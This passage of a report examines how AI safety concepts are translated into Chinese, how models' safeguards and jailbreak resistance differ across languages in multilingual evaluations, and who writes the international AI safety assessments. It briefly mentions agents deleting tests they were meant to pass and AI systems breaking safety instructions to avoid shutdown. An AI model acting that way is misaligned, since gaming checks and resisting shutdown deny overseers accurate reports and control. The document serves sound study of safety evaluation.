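Readers' own opinions were less favorable than the summaries. A Zhihu thread on "AI 2027" had more than 155,000 views within days. One participant took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before, but still criticized it. Others called it semi-science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence US policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants.

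Opinion also seems to have hardened since Duff's study. In September 2026, Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu's post on Zhihu and another social network, Xiaohongshu. Liu had written that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist", distrusted Amodei and dismissed his warnings as alarmism.

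### Alignment in Chinese

The standard Chinese translation of "alignment" is *duiqi* (对齐), which ordinarily means lining things up. WordReference's entry for *alignment* (2025) gives it both for things in a straight line and for a machine part in its correct position. In AI research, its definition is much like the English one. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey in Chinese, defines it as making the behavior of AI systems consistent with human intentions and values.

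The meaning shifts more in the longer phrase *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment", which Chinese writers often use in discussions of ethics and governance. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, an article in a Chinese philosophy journal, Sun calls value alignment the dominant practical approach in the ethical governance of AI. Few alignment researchers in California would describe their work as an approach to ethical governance. Usage also varies within China. In *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, a blog post available in machine translation, minogame complains that a Chinese professor never settles on one definition in an article on the subject.

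The emphasis on values makes one objection to alignment seem stronger. In *Value alignment is a pseudo concept*, Wang Huanchao, a researcher at the Chinese company Tencent, argues that people disagree about values, that a few American companies can't speak for humanity, and that AI also changes its users' values. Wang wants public deliberation to replace alignment, and calls much of today's work "alignment theatre" that makes people feel safer without reducing the risk.

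These are good objections to a company that claims to have built human values into a chatbot. They matter much less when an agent deletes the tests it was supposed to pass, because the programmer's intention is clear and people can see that the agent ignored it without agreeing about ethics. A reader who knows alignment only as "value alignment" could easily conclude that the whole field depends on such agreement.

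Translators into English can create the same kind of confusion. An English page from Liu Chao Lab (2023), at Beijing Normal University, describes a DeepMind philosopher's proposals for how to "calibrate values". The proposals are about alignment, but a search for that word would miss the passage. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, renders the phrase *jiazhi duiqi shixiao* (价值对齐失效) in a government-linked report as "value alignment lapses". Chinese engineers use *shixiao* for the failure of a component, so "value alignment failure" would be at least as accurate and sound more serious.

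### Loss of control and the intelligence explosion

The Chinese term for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控), which people also use for a skidding car or someone who loses their temper. It can describe a brief episode, and doesn't specify who has lost control or whether they could regain it. The strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report* requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. A Chinese headline about *shikong* could therefore refer to anything from a chatbot insulting customers to AI ending human rule.

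The everyday meaning can also make the danger easier to imagine. Duff quotes a Zhihu user who compared humanity to passengers still discussing where to eat seconds before their car goes out of control. Cowhig translates the Global Times headline as a warning about what could happen if AI "gets out of control". The phrase is good ordinary English, but a specialist might not recognize the technical term behind it.

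"Intelligence explosion" has two common translations. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965: an AI system designs a better one, which designs a still better one, and so on. Suppose the first system takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast, and every later system also doubles the speed. The total time is then

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

no matter how many generations there are. In practice, building chips and running experiments would take time that faster thinking couldn't eliminate, so real progress would be slower.

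The more literal translation of "intelligence explosion" is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), which uses the word for a bomb exploding. The alternative, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), uses a word for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out. As jacquesthibs notes, some Chinese readers take *baofa* more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst". A burst could be a year of unusually rapid progress that then slows down, without any AI system improving itself.

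The choice between *baozha* and *baofa* doesn't reliably show how worried a writer is. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a note on the path to superintelligence, uses the stronger *baozha* while arguing that a single, instantaneous explosion is unlikely. It predicts a series of breakthroughs, slowed by shortages of data and energy. The Party's theory journal *Qiushi* used the weaker *baofa* in a November article that warned of a threat to human survival. A Chinese version of the abstract of *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) uses *baozha* in the title and *baofa* in the text, apparently for the same event.

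The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence causes a bigger problem, because *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can also mean "general-purpose AI". If a city promises to support it, one translator may report a plan to match human intelligence and another a plan to develop office chatbots. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* cites the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who noted this ambiguity and found little evidence that Beijing was directing a race to AGI. A national plan from August 2025 supports that conclusion, since its targets are for AI adoption to reach 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. However, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he couldn't see into China's defense sector, and better translation wouldn't reveal a secret program there.

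Chinese and U.S. experts have discussed "terminology clarification" in unofficial talks, along with loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

### Newsletters that translate Chinese texts

ChinAI is one of the oldest sources of English translations of Chinese writing on AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, publishes it most weeks. It is free, though readers can choose to pay, and they also vote on what Ding translates.

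Ding's readers once voted overwhelmingly for a translation of a long report on AI safety and security from CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry. The translation corrected the belief that Chinese officials ignore foreign research on AI safety. The report's four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, and the ministries of industry and public security. They cited a working paper on jailbreaks from a German research center and an international list of security flaws in language models. They also named failures of value alignment among the unknown risks of more capable models. Ding concluded that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow the global debate closely. However, citing foreign research does not necessarily mean agreeing with it.

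Ding also checks the material. The CAICT report describes a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into accepting false rules, but Ding points out that the game was probably ordinary chess. Machine translation would have reproduced the mistake.

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, mostly summarizes policies, papers and company announcements, so readers learn a lot quickly but have to trust Concordia's selection. DigiChina, now at Stanford University, translates policy documents and speeches. In 2018 it published the full text of *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), a computer scientist's lecture to senior members of China's legislature, after ChinAI had published part of it.

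Sinification, another newsletter, translates essays by Chinese scholars and adds comments from specialists. In *China's AI Strategy*, for example, Di thinks China's AI companies are more resilient than American ones but is more pessimistic about AI's effects on society. Chinese state media also publish translations for foreign readers. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, why it is better to go slowly.

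*China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) collects many of these texts, including a 2019 ChinAI translation in which Zeng already called value alignment the biggest challenge for AI. Its compilers, who are not Chinese, warn readers without Chinese-language skills or experience of the country against forming strong views from a few translated sources. They also point out that CSET's translation of China's generative AI standard is based on an early draft that differs from the final version. Quoting it as the current rule could therefore be a mistake even if the translation is accurate.

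All these projects have to choose among far more texts than they can translate. A newsletter for people who worry about AI safety will include Chinese scientists who share the worry, so its readers may come to think such views are more common in China than they are.

### Machine translation and who still lacks access

Translation used to require a lot of paid work. In 2023 the American funder Open Philanthropy looked for people to translate forum posts, podcasts and other free web content, or to supervise professional translators. According to *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, each recruit had to commit at least 20 hours a week for six months, or about 520 hours.

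Machines can now produce a usable first draft of a translation very cheaply. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 translated a long essay, "Keep the Future Human", into 17 languages, including Chinese, for about $45 in total. A Polish reader found the result quite readable apart from a few awkward passages, a French reader called the style soulless, and a Greek reader said it was accurate but didn't sound Greek.

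The model translated "alignment" especially poorly. In Polish, it used a word for leveling a surface or settling accounts. Polish speakers interested in the subject had debated the translation at length and preferred a word for making something suitable for a purpose. A glossary written by people would solve much of this. Today's models are considerably better than Claude Sonnet 4, so cost and basic accuracy are no longer serious barriers.

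A translation also has little effect if few people read it, so a good one on an unknown page will do less than a paragraph on a popular WeChat account. The 2025 study of "AI 2027" found only one full Chinese translation, which its publisher attributed to Google's Gemini 2.5. The translation had 105 views, while the Zhihu thread had more than a thousand times as many. Chinese readers apparently preferred a summary or the English original.

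Machine translation doesn't help readers who can't reach a blocked site. The four essays can be read in China, but the government blocks X and YouTube, where much of the informal argument about AI takes place, and often blocks blogs hosted on WordPress.com. The original *China x AI Reference list* is in Google Docs, which is also blocked. Many researchers use VPNs to get around the blocks, but a student or local official may not want to take the trouble or the risk.

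Foreigners also have trouble accessing Chinese sources. Erickson (2024) warns in *Studying a Closing China* that research based on public Chinese documents is getting harder as China restricts access. Translation software can't help with pages that people outside the country can't open.

Informal English-language forums are also hard for non-native speakers to take part in. Letian Wang, a Chinese member of the Effective Altruism Forum who lives in the West, describes missing a whole sentence while trying to remember what an uncommon word meant. Software can translate a LessWrong post, but arguing in the comments requires writing quickly and understanding years of in-jokes and earlier disputes.

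Being left out of these arguments may affect the quality of people's ideas. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds some views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo vague, as though nobody had tested them in a debate like those on LessWrong. But senior scientists in any country rarely have to defend their speeches on a forum, and the Zhihu thread shows that Chinese readers can argue about alignment in detail without LessWrong.

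### Was language ever the main obstacle?

Language was probably never the main obstacle for Chinese AI researchers. They read and write papers in English, and Chinese technology media cover the most important essays almost immediately. According to Zhang, Chinese political analysts follow the same social media feeds, blogs and papers as American ones but expect to find a coordinated plot against China. At a conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang explained Amodei's beliefs about democracy and AI to a Chinese attendee who reads machine-learning papers and works closely with researchers. The attendee understood the explanation but could hardly believe that Amodei's reasoning was so simple.

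Volunteers who translate safety writing into Chinese may face the same distrust. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) welcomes recent efforts such as Babel Translation and the Zhihu account Thoughts Memo, but expects many Chinese readers to assume that people who warn them have selfish motives. This is weak evidence, because alkjash left China at four and relies partly on family and popular fiction. But Zilan Qian, who published the English version of Wang's essay, similarly writes that Chinese commentators very often attribute a company's commitment to safety to a desire for money, and adds that people outside China do this too.

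Language matters more for officials, managers and students who don't read English easily. They depend on summaries and may never see the argument that a race makes AI less safe. The evidence also comes mostly from people who can read English well, since someone who gave up on an English essay is unlikely to have posted about it. Translating the omitted parts would help readers who depend on summaries, even if it didn't make them trust Anthropic.

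Few American AI researchers can read a Chinese policy document, while nearly all their Chinese counterparts can read an American one. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing the argument that the United States can't slow down AI development unless China does, and that China won't. People in the AI industry often told Thompson that they were not China experts, then defended American strategy on the basis of what China would do.

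## Safety research and testing in languages other than English

Most research on the safety of language models studies how they behave in English, so researchers know less about their behavior in other languages. This focus may also make models less safe in those languages, because a model that learned to refuse harmful requests mainly from English examples may refuse them less reliably in Swahili or Korean. The gap in behavior has nearly disappeared in the best recent models but remains large in many others.

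### Which languages researchers study

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. The team searched Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops for papers containing "safe" or "safety", discarded 28 percent of the results, and recorded which languages the rest studied.

Yong and colleagues counted 118 safety papers from 2024 that studied only English and 35 that studied other languages. English appeared in nearly ten times as many papers as Chinese, although researchers in China write about a third of the world's AI papers by Hung's count. Yong and colleagues also found that researchers rarely devote a whole paper to a language other than English. Those who study English often don't name the language, as though their results applied to every language. The gap between English and other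 languages was widest in research on alignment and on jailbreaks.

These figures classify papers by the language tested, not by where the researchers work. If a team in Shanghai tests a model with English questions, its paper counts as English, so the low figure for Chinese is compatible with the fast growth in safety papers from China that Concordia AI recorded. The search also left out machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where much alignment research appears, and papers on hate speech that don't mention safety.

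A safety dataset can include a language but contain little useful material in it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 safety datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 20,000 examples in 14 languages may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them, checked by a single person. They found good hate-speech data in Hausa and Swahili, but nothing originally written in either language on self-harm or sexual content. One project used the same procedure to translate the same kind of material into both languages, but the Swahili version comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold while the Hausa version failed it.

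### The joint tests in ten languages

In February 2025, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* announced that government AI safety institutes had tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

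The full test had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, nonviolent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Some prompts were harmless, to check whether the models refused too much. The institutes combined human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. For Cantonese and Farsi, the institutes used only part of the set.

A third language model graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable and recorded whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then graded the answers, and their grades overrode the model's when the two differed.

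On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. The rates for most languages were slightly lower than for English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. On privacy, the rate for English was lower than for several other languages, and was below the highest by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attempt succeeded in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. In French, the models scored within about one point of their English results overall, but they were 8 to 10 points worse at resisting these attempts and 6 to 8 points better at protecting private information.

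The machine grader was too lenient. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, people found 111 unacceptable. The machine accepted 59 of these and never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Across languages, its most common mistake was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. This is a problem for the whole field because few research groups can afford human graders in ten languages.

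The models' poor language skills also distorted the results. One model answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, and some answers in Telugu were so garbled that a grader could call them safe. The Canadian team, which graded the Telugu answers, thought the safest response to most of these prompts would have been for the model to say it didn't understand the language, but the models almost never did.

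The exercise is better evidence about how to test models than about how safe today's models are. Both models date from 2024, the reported results come from a single run, and only one person graded the Farsi answers. The Japanese team added that graders could see which model wrote an answer and the machine's decision, which may have influenced them.

### When a translated question tests the wrong thing

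One test question concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's 1922 poem *The Waste Land*. Under the test's rules, copying the poem without permission was a violation, so a model passed if it refused to help. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers as if the users were immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in his work expired at the start of 2016. Copying the poem is therefore legal for these users, but a model passed by refusing to help them.

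A better translation wouldn't fix this flaw, because the correct answer depends on the user's country. British copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so English speakers in London and Toronto should get different answers. If five of 100 copyright questions had the same flaw, a model that correctly applied Canadian law would score up to five points lower than one that refused every question.

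In the Malay test, an English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the translation used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds innocent. A model that refused the English prompt and helped with the Malay one would seem to have weaker safeguards in Malay, although it might have judged both requests correctly.

Researchers disagree about how much translation errors affect overall results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) found that translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how much harder a particular prompt was to handle safely in another language, though a few severe mistranslations produced extreme results. Marx and Dunaiski, in a 2026 study cited by Onuoha and colleagues, found that translation quality was the main reason for the remaining differences between languages. Either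 way, native speakers need to check individual questions, because an average doesn't show which ones are faulty.

Local details can also affect how models respond to harmful requests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), by the American company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, contains 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Native Korean speakers translated the tasks. For about half the tasks, they also made versions that replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones, which let the researchers separate the effect of language from that of setting. In one example, Meta's Llama 4 blocked a request about smuggling from Mexico to the United States but answered a matching request about smuggling from China to Korea.

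Twelve of 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean to tasks without local references, and the average harm score was about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale. The team had expected Korean settings to weaken the safeguards. Part of the difference was an artifact of the prompts, which their writers had refined in English against American models. The wording seems to have become less effective in translation.

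When the researchers replaced the elaborate prompts with one or two plain sentences, the average difference shrank to 0.9 points, but its direction varied by type of model. Closed models complied with harmful requests 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often. Some models also refused harmless Korean requests up to about twice as often as the English versions, so Korean users may get worse service because of the extra caution.

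### Whether models still behave worse in other languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a leading model's safeguards failed on less than 1 percent of harmful requests in English, but on up to 79 percent in languages with little training text. Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in such languages as in widely used ones, even when users weren't trying to get around the safeguards.

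Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail, the test by Deng's team, on 13 newer models. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5 percent of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2 percent in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The table shows the difference between the two groups of languages for some of the models. A positive number means a model was less safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

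| Model | Difference in unsafe answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8B) | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |

The paper says that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a gap within one point of zero, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro contradicts this. It still shows clearly that the gap has almost closed for several leading models and remains wide for some others, especially small ones. A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe, since a model that answers every harmful request in every language has no gap.

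Some models are now less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of models from five companies and found that 22 were least safe in English. The team tested each model at several randomness settings, so some of the 22 are the same model, and 16 are versions of Grok. Across all the Grok configurations, 22.0 percent of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain the lower Bengali rate, because the researchers found signs of it in only about 2 percent of Grok's safe answers.

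Newer models also do well on *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026), where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores in all four languages tested, including English. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. This understates the gap because the four-language score includes English. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages, a gap of about 0.16.

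Safety gaps are larger in less widely studied languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 18 percent in English to 41 percent in Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B were each 15 points worse in Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101 seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English only because it understood so little Yoruba. These are older models, and the best current ones would probably do better, but the gap still affects the many people who use cheap or free models.

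Developers may also have fixed the failures that are easiest to measure. According to Onuoha and colleagues, Marx and Dunaiski found that recent commercial models mostly resisted single harmful requests in less-resourced languages, but in longer conversations still gave harmful answers about 42 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model and language. MultiJail consists of single requests and has been public since 2023, so a good score on it does not guarantee that a model is safe in a real conversation.

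### Local testing and alignment

Researchers outside the English-speaking world are best placed to do this work. A Malay speaker notices that *menyalin* is too mild, and someone in Seoul knows which Korean agency corresponds to an American one. The work is also cheap compared with training a frontier model, because anyone with access to a model can test it. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* mentions a challenge, held before the joint exercise, in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and Asian languages.

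Critics may say that such projects draw researchers toward content safety and away from alignment. Many of the prompts in the joint exercise were about pirated software, tax fraud and similar matters, which have little to do with losing control of AI. If the few safety researchers in Kenya spend a year translating and grading these prompts, they have no time to study deception. The division of labor could also become permanent, with laboratories in California working on alignment and everyone else checking whether the results hold in other languages. Yong and colleagues' finding that the language gap is widest in alignment research makes this worry more credible.

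The usual argument for testing safeguards in other languages is that developers train them mostly in English. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) and *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) both make this argument. Both papers come from Cohere, a Canadian company that builds multilingual models and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The argument is still sound, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest, and the victims could live anywhere. Nearly a third of the tasks in *ROK-FORTRESS* concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, so local testing can address catastrophic misuse as well as offensive content.

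Testing models in different languages is also a good way to study whether alignment training generalizes. A harmful request means the same thing in English and Swahili, so a model that refuses it only in English has learned something narrower than its developers intended. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in less-resourced languages, but the models often failed to refuse the harmful ones. Adjusting the connection between this internal distinction and refusal improved the models' behavior without retraining.

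Much of the existing testing is too narrow to support this reply. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that multilingual tests usually check only whether a model refuses, so they miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. If a model already does equally well in every language on the existing lists of forbidden questions, translating another list would add little.

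*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the institutes' next joint exercise, which tested AI agents in English and eight other languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Researchers could extend these tests to loss of control. In Fangcun AI's tests, a DeepSeek model almost always left its shutdown software alone when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. A team in Nairobi could give the same instruction in Swahili and check whether the model still leaves the software alone.

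## The International AI Safety Report: who takes part in shared assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known attempt to give governments a shared account of the evidence on AI risk. Nominees from 29 countries advised on the second edition, published in February 2026, but people at American and British institutions wrote most of it. A newer United Nations panel has many more members from developing countries, but the US government objects to it.

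### How the report is made

The governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park asked for the International AI Safety Report series. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun but is much more worried about AI. The report summarizes existing research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.

More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, but most of them commented on the text and did not write it. Bengio and colleagues explain that just over 30 people wrote the report and that outside specialists checked the early drafts. A combined draft then went to 24 senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel whose members came from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The writers decided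 which comments to act on.

No government could strike out a sentence of the International AI Safety Report, whereas governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report's method is faster and protects the text from political bargaining, but it leaves governments free to ignore the result.

The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser or supporting government. If China's nominee comments on the chapter about loss of control, this shows that a Chinese scientist took the chapter seriously enough to read it, but not that the Chinese government accepts its conclusions.

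Not all the nominees are safety researchers. A July 2025 list of the *International AI Safety Report* panel's members includes China's nominee, Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction. But Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer, Kenya an official from its communications ministry, and Italy a legal expert. The senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both professors at Tsinghua University. They also included Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because of its emphasis on existential risk, so the report did not rely only on people who share Bengio's worries.

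### Where the writers work

The 2026 report names 33 writers besides Bengio. The table sorts them by the country where their institution has its headquarters.

| Country | Writers | Nominees on the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 1 |
| 23 other countries | 0 | 23 |
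| Independent or unclear | 3 | – |

Of the 30 writers whose institution's country is clear, 24 work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, works for an institution outside North America and Europe. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Nigeria each have a nominee on the panel but no writer.

The United States is in the opposite position, with 11 writers but no government nominee. The July 2025 list still included an American, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, but the published report doesn't include the United States among the panel's countries or explain the change.

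Chinese AI companies are also missing from the 18 companies that reviewed the draft. The reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, South Korea's Naver and LG AI Research, and Digital Umuganda, a small Rwandan firm, but none of the nine Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's review of safety disclosures. This is a serious gap because the report has a chapter on open-weight models, and Chinese companies make the best ones.

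Some writers at Oxford or Stanford may have grown up in countries that have no writers in the table. A few organizations also have staff in several countries, so the counts could easily be off by one or two.

### Languages and readers

The full report is in English. Its opening pages describe the authors and the review in detail but don't mention official translations. An adviser in Jakarta or Santiago would have to read a long technical text in English to comment on the draft, which probably affects whom governments nominate.

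Chinese academics noticed the report quickly. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduced it to Chinese readers on WeChat within the month. Liu and Yuan, both research assistants at a center for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked whether the world had become safer since the first edition or faced a more complicated situation. This is good evidence of awareness, but an article by two research assistants doesn't show that the report has influenced Chinese policy.

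The report has had a clearer influence at the United Nations. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, cites it on several subjects, including the danger of relying on companies to test their own models. However, Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the citations are not an independent judgment of the earlier report's quality.

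### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments also cooperate through an international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members compare ways of testing models, as in the joint exercise in ten languages. Kenya was the only African founder, and the founders did not include India, China or any Latin American country.

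A network of testing bodies tends to attract governments that have staff who can test models, and few governments do. According to the United Nations report, even most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A country without such staff could join the network but would have little to contribute.

China has the staff to take part in the network, so its absence has more to do with politics. Creating the China AI Safety and Development Association didn't make China a member. Some Chinese experts want the results of safety tests to count across borders. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen, who chairs China's working group on AI safety standards, has suggested exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's evaluations. Mutual recognition would require a laboratory in Shanghai and an institute in London to agree, for example, on what counts as successful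 self-replication. The network is developing shared methods without China, which makes such an agreement harder.

The Chinese government prefers to work through the United Nations, where every country has a seat. It has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to coordinate AI rules.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve for three years and don't represent their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

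The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. Among writers whose institutions could be matched to a country, the *International AI Safety Report* has none at an institution in either region, so the UN panel gives people from these regions a new role as authors.

The change is smaller if one counts members by workplace, as in the table above. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a Senegalese member who teaches at Princeton, an Egyptian at ETH Zurich, a Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada and an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon. Eight of the 40 members hold posts at American universities, but only two of those eight are listed as American. Researchers abroad may still know their home countries well, but a professor at Princeton is less likely than one in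 Dakar to know how Senegalese officials cope with an AI system that works badly in Wolof.

The panel's wider range of subjects also leaves less room for safety specialists. One member studies radiation in space, and another designs optimization algorithms. Concordia AI describes the two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, as mainly interested in applying AI and building countries' capacity to use and govern it. Wang has some record on safety, having signed a 2024 declaration calling for global cooperation on AI risks. But China's best-known voices on loss of control, such as Yao and Zeng, are not on the panel.

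Even so, the panel's first report treats loss of control as a real problem. It warns that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and describes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members declared a broad consensus on the text, though none had to agree with every point. This is some of the best evidence that the concern isn't confined to English-speaking countries. This evidence would be stronger if the two reports were more independent. At least three people besides Bengio worked on both: Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, Balaraman Ravindran of India and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany.

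The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offers the summary in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, but the full text only in English and French. An official in Lima can therefore read the conclusions in Spanish, but not the evidence for them. In China's state media, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, but the article was in English, so it was mainly for foreign readers.

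### The vote on the panel

The General Assembly approved the panel's members on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States asked for the vote and that it and Paraguay voted no. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, but its findings could help governments that want to regulate AI.

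Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, a manager at a large state-owned bank. A panel that includes every region will include people whose independence other governments doubt.

Supporters wanted different things from the panel. Britain stressed scientific rigor and asked the members to publish rules for handling disagreements. China asked them to treat capacity-building as a core issue. A panel with one budget and 40 part-time members can't give full attention to both deceptive AI systems and the shortage of data centers in Africa, so its later reports will show which request had more influence. Its mandate also excludes military AI.

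### Thirty years of collaboration on AI

Shared assessments are easier to write when researchers in different countries already work together. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined coauthorship and citations in nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that research increasingly centers on two poles, the United States and China.

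Counts of joint papers would be misleading because large countries have many with everyone. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for about 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5 percent of Italy's, so the link with Tunisia was closer than the totals suggest.

Gallo and colleagues therefore compared the real links with random ones. For each year, they generated 500 imaginary networks. Every country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of joint papers, but chance decided which countries worked together. They then calculated

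*z* = (*w* − *E*) / *σ*

where *w* is the real number of joint papers between two countries, *E* is the average number in the random networks, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number varies. Suppose two countries wrote 60 papers together, while the random networks gave an average of 40 with a standard deviation of 8. Then *z* is 2.5, and the two countries work together much more than chance would predict. The team called a link significant if *z* averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

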